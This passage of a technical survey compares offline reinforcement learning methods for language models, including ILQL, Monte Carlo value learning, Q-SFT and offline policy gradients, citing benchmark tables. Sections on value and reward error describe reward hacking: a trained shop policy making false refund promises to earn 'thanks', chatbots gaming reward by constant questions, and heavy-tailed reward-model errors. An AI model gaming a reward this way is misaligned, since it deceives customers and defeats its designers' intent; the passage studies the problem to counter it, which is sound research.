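The theorem that batch-constrained policies have no extrapolation error applies to deterministic problems, and writing one reply is one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models it with a return that depends only on the finished string. The theorem then applies in full if the score is also deterministic, as when a program checks an answer.

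But the guarantee requires every pair of history and token that the policy can reach to appear in the log, and only one path leads to each history. The policy can therefore pick the best recorded reply to exactly the same message, but it can't compose a new one.

In a conversation, the guarantee of Fujimoto and colleagues no longer holds once the customer replies, because the reply is random. If a question leads to a solved case 70% of the time, 100 examples estimate that rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while a single example gives an estimate of either 0 or 100%. The customer may also write something that never appears in the log, in which case the log contains no next token for the policy to choose. So for dialogue, too, the case for these methods depends on generalisation and experiments.

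### Value error and reward error

Staying close to the data limits errors in the Q-values, but it can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. For example, the Batch Q chatbots earned their reward by constantly asking questions.

Suppose the shop counts a case as solved if the customer says thanks. In 20% of replies, clerks promise a refund that the shop won't pay, and the customer always says thanks. The other 80% are honest and get thanks 60% of the time. The log contains many examples of both, so the Q-values of 1 and 0.6 can be exactly right. A policy with a KL penalty still makes the false promise 55% of the time at $c = 0.25$ and 93% of the time at $c = 0.1$. No reasonable cut-off would exclude an option with a probability of 0.2.

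Most research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's judgements and then trains a language model to write text that scores highly. RLHF typically penalises KL divergence from a reference model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually spread this penalty over the tokens and add the reward model's score at the end. This objective closely resembles the KL-control objective of Jaques and colleagues, but the penalty serves a different purpose. As Kwa and colleagues explain, RLHF learns from text that the current policy has just written, so its advantages are accurate. The error is in the reward model, and the penalty is meant to keep the policy near text on which that model is reliable.

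"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful. Suppose the base model writes some string once in a billion replies, and the reward model overrates it by a million points. If the policy writes it once in 100,000 replies, the average reward rises by 10, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0001. A token-level cut-off might not help, since a string of just nine tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, is this rare.

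If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can instead make true quality arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for adversarial strings that would raise the reward substantially with little KL divergence, and found none. Using the best string in 1% of replies would add more than 13 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

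The shop's reward is bounded, which also rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The false refund promise remains a problem because it can arise without an extreme score or an unlikely reply.

Recent work has changed the penalty or tried to fix the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalise large increases in probability much more heavily. In the one-in-a-billion example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 0.095, more than 1,000 times the KL divergence. The paper proves that such a constraint bounds reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This addresses extreme scores on rare text but would do little about the refund promise.

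Other researchers object that a KL penalty also blocks useful changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) grants that token-level penalties reduce reward hacking significantly but finds them too restrictive, so it instead constrains the distribution of the reward model's internal representations. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward and, under some assumptions, the reward model is more accurate.

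*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a bad reward without repairing it. The paper recommends correcting the reward, and notes that some recent large-scale training with rule-based rewards succeeded without a KL penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of accurate labels to repair a reward model before optimisation, and finds that the choice of outputs to label affects how much the final policy loses.

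With an offline log, the shop could check which promised refunds it actually paid, correct those rewards and train again.

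## Later methods and tests on larger language models

The original ILQL experiments used networks the size of GPT-2 small, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs on other tasks or with larger models. Independent tests have since used models with up to nine billion parameters. In these tests, ILQL usually beats plain imitation but often does worse than a simpler method that learns values without Bellman backups.

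### Suggesting replies to service agents

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ILQL on a problem close to the shop's. The system suggests a reply and a human agent decides whether to use it, so the suggestion only has to mean roughly what the agent would have written. The reward is 1 if an automatic similarity score between the suggestion and the agent's actual reply reaches 0.6, and 0 otherwise. The datasets cover retail customer service, film tickets, and bookings such as hotels and trains. Each reply is a complete episode, so the reward doesn't depend on how the customer responds.

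The researchers first cloned the human replies with a small language model, then used it to generate the offline dataset. They therefore knew the behaviour policy's probabilities exactly, which is almost never possible with a real log. This let them replace ILQL's penalty, which favours the recorded token over the rest of the vocabulary, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the cloned model and the policy that the Q-values imply. A moderate weight on this penalty helped, but performance fell once the weight exceeded about 0.05.

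ILQL worked better at ranking replies than at writing them, so in the main comparison the cloned model writes several candidates and each method picks one. The table gives the average reward.

| Method used for ranking | Retail customer service | Film tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 0.251 | 0.388 |
| Cloning of the best replies only | 0.266 | 0.426 |
| Decision transformer | 0.257 | 0.442 |
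| ILQL | 0.285 | 0.439 |

ILQL clearly leads on the first dataset and is about level with the decision transformer on the second. But a decision transformer can also write the reply itself, and when it did so on the retail data, it scored 0.321, against 0.276 for the cloned model. Sodhi and colleagues recommend the decision transformer as the practical choice.

They attribute ILQL's strength at ranking replies to its trained critic. Its weakness at generating them may be partly due to the software they used, trlX, whose default filter can let through tokens whose values are overestimated. When the candidates are complete replies, the cloned model has already removed most of the nonsense before the critic scores them.

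Sodhi and colleagues also doubt that Q-learning offers much advantage on this task. They suggest that text generation has a tree structure, which rules out stitching, so a decision transformer should do about as well as ILQL.

They also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online method that repeatedly samples text from the current policy and makes the better samples more likely. It scored 0.274 on the retail data, no better than cloning. Each pass through the data took 1.95 hours, compared with 1.24 for the decision transformer. Sampling fresh text doesn't guarantee a better result, at least with a model of 82 million parameters and a reward that is usually 0.

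### Eight tasks with many turns

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, built a benchmark in which decisions have consequences several turns later. Five of its eight tasks are text games, which use GPT-2 small. The other three are simulated conversations: two guessing games, which use GPT-2 medium, and a car sale, which uses the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL.

The most interesting baseline is Monte Carlo value learning. It trains the Q-value of each token to predict the return that the conversation went on to have:

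$$L_{MC} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(h_t,a_t) - R_t)^2\big], \qquad R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At best, the fitted values equal those of the behaviour policy, so this method is a form of single-step RL. Unlike in the earlier version, the targets contain no estimates from the network itself, so an error in one value can't enter the target for another. A reward at the end of a conversation also reaches the first token immediately. However, the targets are noisier because each one includes the randomness of the whole conversation. Decoding works much as in ILQL.

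In the table, 50 is the average return in the dataset and 100 is the maximum. Filtered cloning imitates only the more successful runs.

| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| House, location given | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
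| House, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL outperforms plain behavioral cloning on every task, though by only 0.1 on chess, and outperforms filtered cloning on every task except car sales. But Monte Carlo learning outperforms ILQL on chess endgames and all three conversation tasks. In Guess My City, where each wrong question loses a point, Monte Carlo learning needed about 1.3 fewer questions per game than ILQL.

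ILQL does best on tasks that require stitching. The maze dataset has 1,240 runs, each confined to one of three sections, so no run goes from the start to the goal. About 85% of the moves are random. When given its position, ILQL still found nearly the shortest routes, with an average score of −6.97, compared with −6.84 for an optimal player and −48.1 for Monte Carlo learning. In the house task, the agent must carry stale food from the living room to the fridge. The data come from two programs, each acting optimally in one half of the house and randomly in the other. ILQL combined their strengths, as in the earlier example of the two clerks.

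These games suit repeated backups because their states recur. The maze has only 25 positions, and the text gives the agent's position. In the endgame data, about 93% of board positions are unique. Free conversation is probably closer to the endgames, which would explain much of the pattern in the table. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest instead that Bellman backups may be harder to scale to complex text. The two explanations are compatible. If each backup adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction and the discount is 0.99, a value 100 tokens before the end is off by about 0.63. A network that never trains on the same history twice has little chance to correct that error.

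The settings complicate the comparison, however. ILQL used $\tau = 0.99$ in the mazes and 0.7 everywhere else, so outside the mazes its target was fairly close to that of single-step RL. Its losses there reflect the difficulty of learning through backups more than the merits of looking for the best continuation. Decoding strength also differed. In the conversations, $\beta$ was 16 for Monte Carlo learning and 4 for ILQL, so an advantage of 0.2 multiplied a token's weight by about 25 and 2.2 respectively. If 4 was the best setting for ILQL, its values were probably too noisy to support stronger weighting. If another setting would have worked better, the benchmark understates what ILQL can do.

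The conversations about cities and cars were also between programs. Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 1,000 GPT-3.5 conversations, used them to generate 100,000 more for each guessing game, and scored the trained agents against simulated partners. They say the benchmark measures learning algorithms, not skill at talking to people. A prompted GPT-4 scored 95.7 and 92.3 on the two guessing games, above every trained model, but 15.4 on Wordle. They attribute its lead on the guessing games to the data having come from GPT-3.5, a related model.

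Online PPO won 88.4% of the endgames, compared with 69.3% for Monte Carlo learning and 56.7% for ILQL. To test whether PPO did better because it generated its own data, the researchers trained models to imitate the games it had recorded during training. These models won only 39% to 41% of games in most versions of the test. So PPO's advantage came largely from learning by trial and error, although the researchers didn't run ILQL on the same games. PPO was also the least predictable method. In the maze, its performance sometimes rose and then collapsed, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

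### The same two methods at eight and nine billion parameters

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) again compared ILQL and Monte Carlo values, with much larger models on one task, WebShop. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated shopping site for an item that fits a description, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under 140 dollars. The score is the share of requested attributes that the purchase satisfies. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B by training a small set of added weights on 2,000 shopping sessions recorded by GPT-4. They used GPT-2 for the twenty questions and car sales tasks.

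The paper's own contribution, BOOST, has the language model write a synthetic trajectory for every real one. The model starts from the real trajectory's first two steps, then generates both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. A small extra network learns how much weight to give each trajectory, real or synthetic. An inner training loop fits the language model to the weighted data, and an outer loop adjusts the trajectory weights so that the model also does well on a small set of real validation trajectories.

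Higher is better in the table below, but the three tasks have different scales.

| Task and model | Data | Monte Carlo | ILQL | Monte Carlo with BOOST | ILQL with BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen-3.5-9B | Low | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Low | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | High | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Car sales, GPT-2 | Low | 26.73 | 27.22 | 40.92 | 34.91 |
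| Car sales, GPT-2 | High | 32.27 | 35.33 | 41.42 | 37.36 |
| Twenty questions, GPT-2 | Low | 1.01 | 0.38 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
| Twenty questions, GPT-2 | High | 2.22 | 2.60 | 3.48 | 5.83 |

ILQL is ahead in five of the seven rows without BOOST, but Monte Carlo learning is ahead in six when BOOST is added. The results from larger models don't settle which method is better. On WebShop, plain ILQL did better with little data and worse with more. Each score averages only 64 attempts, so the Qwen difference of 0.07 is smaller than its standard error. These two models were also tested on only one task, and nine billion parameters is modest for a model in 2026.

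These numbers do not settle how well token-level values work, partly because Verma and colleagues define an action as a complete utterance. They also list a weight of 10 on the conservative penalty for both methods, whereas LMRL Gym used 0.001 in its conversations. If the two programs scale the term in the same way, a penalty this strong would lower the values of rare good choices, as in the earlier calculation with much smaller weights. ILQL would then pass the lowered values back to earlier steps, while Monte Carlo targets would be unaffected.

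Simply adding the synthetic trajectories to the training data lowered ILQL's score in five of the seven settings. A real log records what customers or websites did in response to an action, but in a synthetic trajectory the model generates the response, so the learned values come to reflect the model's predictions about the environment. BOOST tended to give more weight to synthetic trajectories that resembled real ones. The correlations between weight and distance from the real data were −0.26, −0.49 and −0.10 on the three tasks. This weighting is a kind of soft batch constraint, applied to the data instead of the policy.

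BOOST's gains should be discounted somewhat, because the algorithm trains the language model directly on the validation trajectories, which come from the same product or word categories as the test. Plain training, as the researchers describe it, does not use those trajectories. A fairer comparison is with an earlier method that uses the same validation data but learns only one weight for all real data and one for all synthetic data. BOOST beat that method in five of six comparisons, usually by less than it beat plain training. Still, the choice of data affected WebShop results more than the choice between ILQL and Monte Carlo values.

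### Storing values in the token probabilities

In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) attribute ILQL's trouble with larger models to its value heads and its use of regression. The value heads start from random weights, so the critic reuses the language model's internal representation of the text but not its learned probabilities for the next word. The regression targets also keep changing as the network learns, which earlier work had linked to poor results in large networks.

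Q-SFT keeps the language model's own output layer and trains its token probabilities to store values. It assumes that rewards are scaled so that every return lies between 0 and 1. If $w$ is the value target for a recorded token $a$, the loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w \log p(a|s) + \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{b \neq a} \log p(b|s)\Big]$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With $w = 1$ for every token, this is ordinary fine-tuning. A recorded token with a low target gets less of the probability, and the rest goes in equal parts to all other tokens. The target itself is

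$$w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{\bar{p}(a'|s')}{\pi_\beta(a'|s')}$$

with $\bar{p}$ from a slowly changing copy of the network and $\pi_\beta$ from a separately cloned model.

The division is needed because the trained probability reflects both how valuable a response is and how often it was used. The shop's two openings, the question and the apology, are each used half the time and are worth 0.8 and 0.4. A network that fits the loss exactly gives the question a probability of about $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the apology 0.2, and spreads the remaining 0.4 over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing each opening's probability by its behaviour probability of 0.5 recovers the two values.

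Hong and colleagues prove that, for any action whose value isn't negligible, the trained probability lies between $\pi_\beta(a|s)\,Q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$. The method is conservative in that it never overstates a value.

The ratio in the target isn't protected in the same way. In the example, each of the other 50,255 or so tokens has a probability of about 0.000008. If the cloned model gives one of them 0.000001, the ratio is 8, though no return in the problem can exceed 1. The maximum, as written, ranges over the whole vocabulary and would select such a token. Any working version has to exclude unlikely tokens from the maximum, so it still has to decide which tokens are in the support.

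Decoding has the opposite bias. The final policy is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\, e^{\beta p(a|s)}$$

and uses the trained probability without dividing it. Suppose one token is worth 1 but makes up only 1% of the data, while the other 99% goes to a token worth 0.5. Their trained probabilities are about 0.01 and 0.495. At $\beta = 4$ the policy picks the better token about 0.14% of the time, less often than the people in the log did. ILQL's rule with correct Q-values would raise it to 7%. The theorem bounds each value separately, and that doesn't guarantee that a better token gets the larger number. Q-SFT should therefore work best where good choices are already common, or at least where the competing tokens are about equally common.

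On twenty questions, with GPT-2 medium, Q-SFT averaged −13.1, against −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues left out Monte Carlo learning, which had scored −13.9 in LMRL Gym. On Wordle, ILQL was marginally ahead, at −2.08 against −2.11. The researchers had replaced the pretrained weights with random ones for Wordle because its guesses look so little like ordinary text. Neither method therefore had any prior knowledge to preserve, and in that case their argument predicts a near-tie.

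The largest gap was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks such as putting a vase in a safe. The base model was LLaVA-1.6, which takes images and text. Averaged over six types of task, Q-SFT succeeded 22% of the time, ordinary fine-tuning about 14% and ILQL 9.5%. This is one of the few tests in which ILQL did worse than imitation.

Hong and colleagues claim more generally that supervised methods often beat Q-learning on language tasks, citing Sodhi and colleagues and LMRL Gym. The LMRL Gym scores seem inconsistent with this claim, since ILQL beat filtered cloning in nine of ten rows. Hong and colleagues also cite Sodhi and colleagues for disappointing results in larger networks, but that work's main comparison of model sizes, from 82 million to 355 million parameters, does not include ILQL.

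Their own test of model size is better evidence. They trained both methods on a tenth of the twenty-questions data, starting from GPT-2 medium and from models two and five times as large. Q-SFT's lead was significant with the larger models. A model's prior knowledge matters most when task data is scarce, so the result fits the claim that adding a new value head wastes some of that knowledge. But the test covered only one game, and the largest model was GPT-2 XL.

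### Backing up only what a model proposes

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, leave the large model alone. It only suggests actions, and a much smaller network learns their values. In a state $s'$ the model, usually Qwen-1.5 with seven billion parameters, proposes $k = 5$ actions, which form a set $\mathcal{C}^k(s')$. The training target considers nothing else:

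$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{C}^k(s')} Q(s',a')$$

This method is nearly the same as BCQ, but it uses a pretrained model to propose actions instead of one fitted to the batch. DBCQ made the same substitution for chatbots. Because the pretrained model can propose actions that are missing from the log, the offline version adds a conservative penalty, which also applies only to the proposed actions.

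Instead of always picking the candidate with the highest Q-value, as DBCQ did, Yan and colleagues choose among the five samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. If four of the five are copies of one sensible action, that action has four entries in the draw, so with useless Q-values the policy simply falls back to the language model's own preferences. They prove that as $k$ grows the policy approaches

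$$\pi(a|s) \propto p(a|s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the language model. The same formula gives the best policy in KL-control for a single choice. Sampling candidates and penalising divergence from a prior thus lead to the same place, provided that the final choice is soft.

The actions here are short phrases such as "go to a room", and a simple rule converts the model's output into a legal move. There are at most 50 legal moves in ALFWorld and eight in a cooking game called Overcooked. On the ALFWorld task of picking up and placing objects, conservative Q-learning over all actions succeeded 3% of the time, behaviour cloning 31%, and conservative Q-learning restricted to proposed actions 80%. In Overcooked, the restricted version learned to deliver a salad from about 1,000 recorded steps. The unrestricted version failed to learn this from 12,000 steps but did learn it from 24,000,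 and then scored higher than the restricted version had with 4,000, the most data Yan and colleagues gave it. Such a restriction seems to matter most when data is scarce.

The number of proposals involves the familiar trade-off. When a 14-billion-parameter model proposed actions on training tasks, the success rate rose from 73% with five proposals to 92% with ten, then fell to 73% with fifteen. Yan and colleagues suspect that the extra proposals include actions the Q-network has never seen in those states.

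A Q-network trained this way also works with other language models. After training on proposals from the seven-billion-parameter model, it raised Llama-3-8B's success rate on the same tasks from 4% to 88%. A four-billion-parameter model that failed every time on its own reached 62%. On unfamiliar tasks, the two models reached 54% and 38%, respectively. A developer can therefore replace the large model without retraining the Q-network. This would be impossible with ILQL heads attached to the old model.

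All of this depends on a short list of legal moves. Customer service has no such list, so the candidates would have to be complete replies, as in CHAI. Other work assigns values to units larger than a token but smaller than a conversation. *VerifierQ* (2024) applies expectile and conservative ideas to steps of reasoning, and *QLASS* (2025) uses Q-values to guide an agent's search.

### Learning from a log without values

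In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (September 2026), Anand, Pachika and colleagues dropped the value function. They trained six code-writing models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a fixed set of 8,321 programs that people had submitted for 609 programming problems. A program earned 1 if it passed all its tests, −0.1 if it ran but failed, −0.5 if it crashed or timed out, and −1 if it did not compile.

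The method is an offline policy gradient. It compares four programs for the same problem and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. With rewards of 1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1, the advantages are about 1.53, 0.07, −0.47 and −1.13. The method rescales these advantages within the group. It then raises the probability of every token in a program with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Advantage-weighted regression can't lower token probabilities in this way.

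Anand and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding Q-learning. The first is that a language model has already learned from human-written code, so human submissions resemble what it would write. Training offline on them is therefore nearly the same as training on the model's own samples, and the distribution mismatch that causes problems for Q-learning methods is small.

Their second reason, based on their reading of the ILQL paper, is that extracting a policy from the value head during generation makes language models unstable. But in the picture-question experiments by Snell and colleagues, advantage-weighted training was the less stable option. A large $\beta$ can still cause problems during generation, but the results for the code models show that moving the extraction into training does not fix instability.

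The gains were substantial at first. On a benchmark of simple Python problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose by a relative 48% for the smallest model and by 15% and 31% for two of the larger ones. Because the models did not have to write or run any code during training, ten passes through the data took only 35 minutes to about six and a half hours on a single graphics card.

Performance then collapsed with longer training. At one learning rate, the smallest model peaked after four passes and solved nothing by the seventh. Similar collapses occurred in every model family. The advantages stayed stable throughout, but the log-probabilities of the recorded tokens spread further apart. Their variance was above 3,000 in some failed runs and below 0.12 in runs with very low learning rates, which were stable but learned little.

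Negative advantages are a likely contributor. Lowering a bad program's probability reduces the loss without limit, because a log-probability has no lower bound. With a fixed dataset, the model also keeps training on the same bad programs long after it has stopped writing anything like them. In online training, those programs would disappear from the samples. The objective has no KL penalty or other term to limit the decrease in probability. Anand and colleagues recommend watching the variance and stopping early, which at least doesn't require a simulator or live users.

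Code also suits this approach better than conversation. A program is a single answer with an immediate score, so there is no need to work out which of several turns made the difference. The dataset also has many answers to the same problem, some right and some wrong, and the advantages come from comparing them. The shop's log has only one reply to each exact history. Computing an advantage there would require either grouping customers whose complaints are similar enough to compare or training a network to predict how each conversation would normally turn out, which would mean estimating a state value again.
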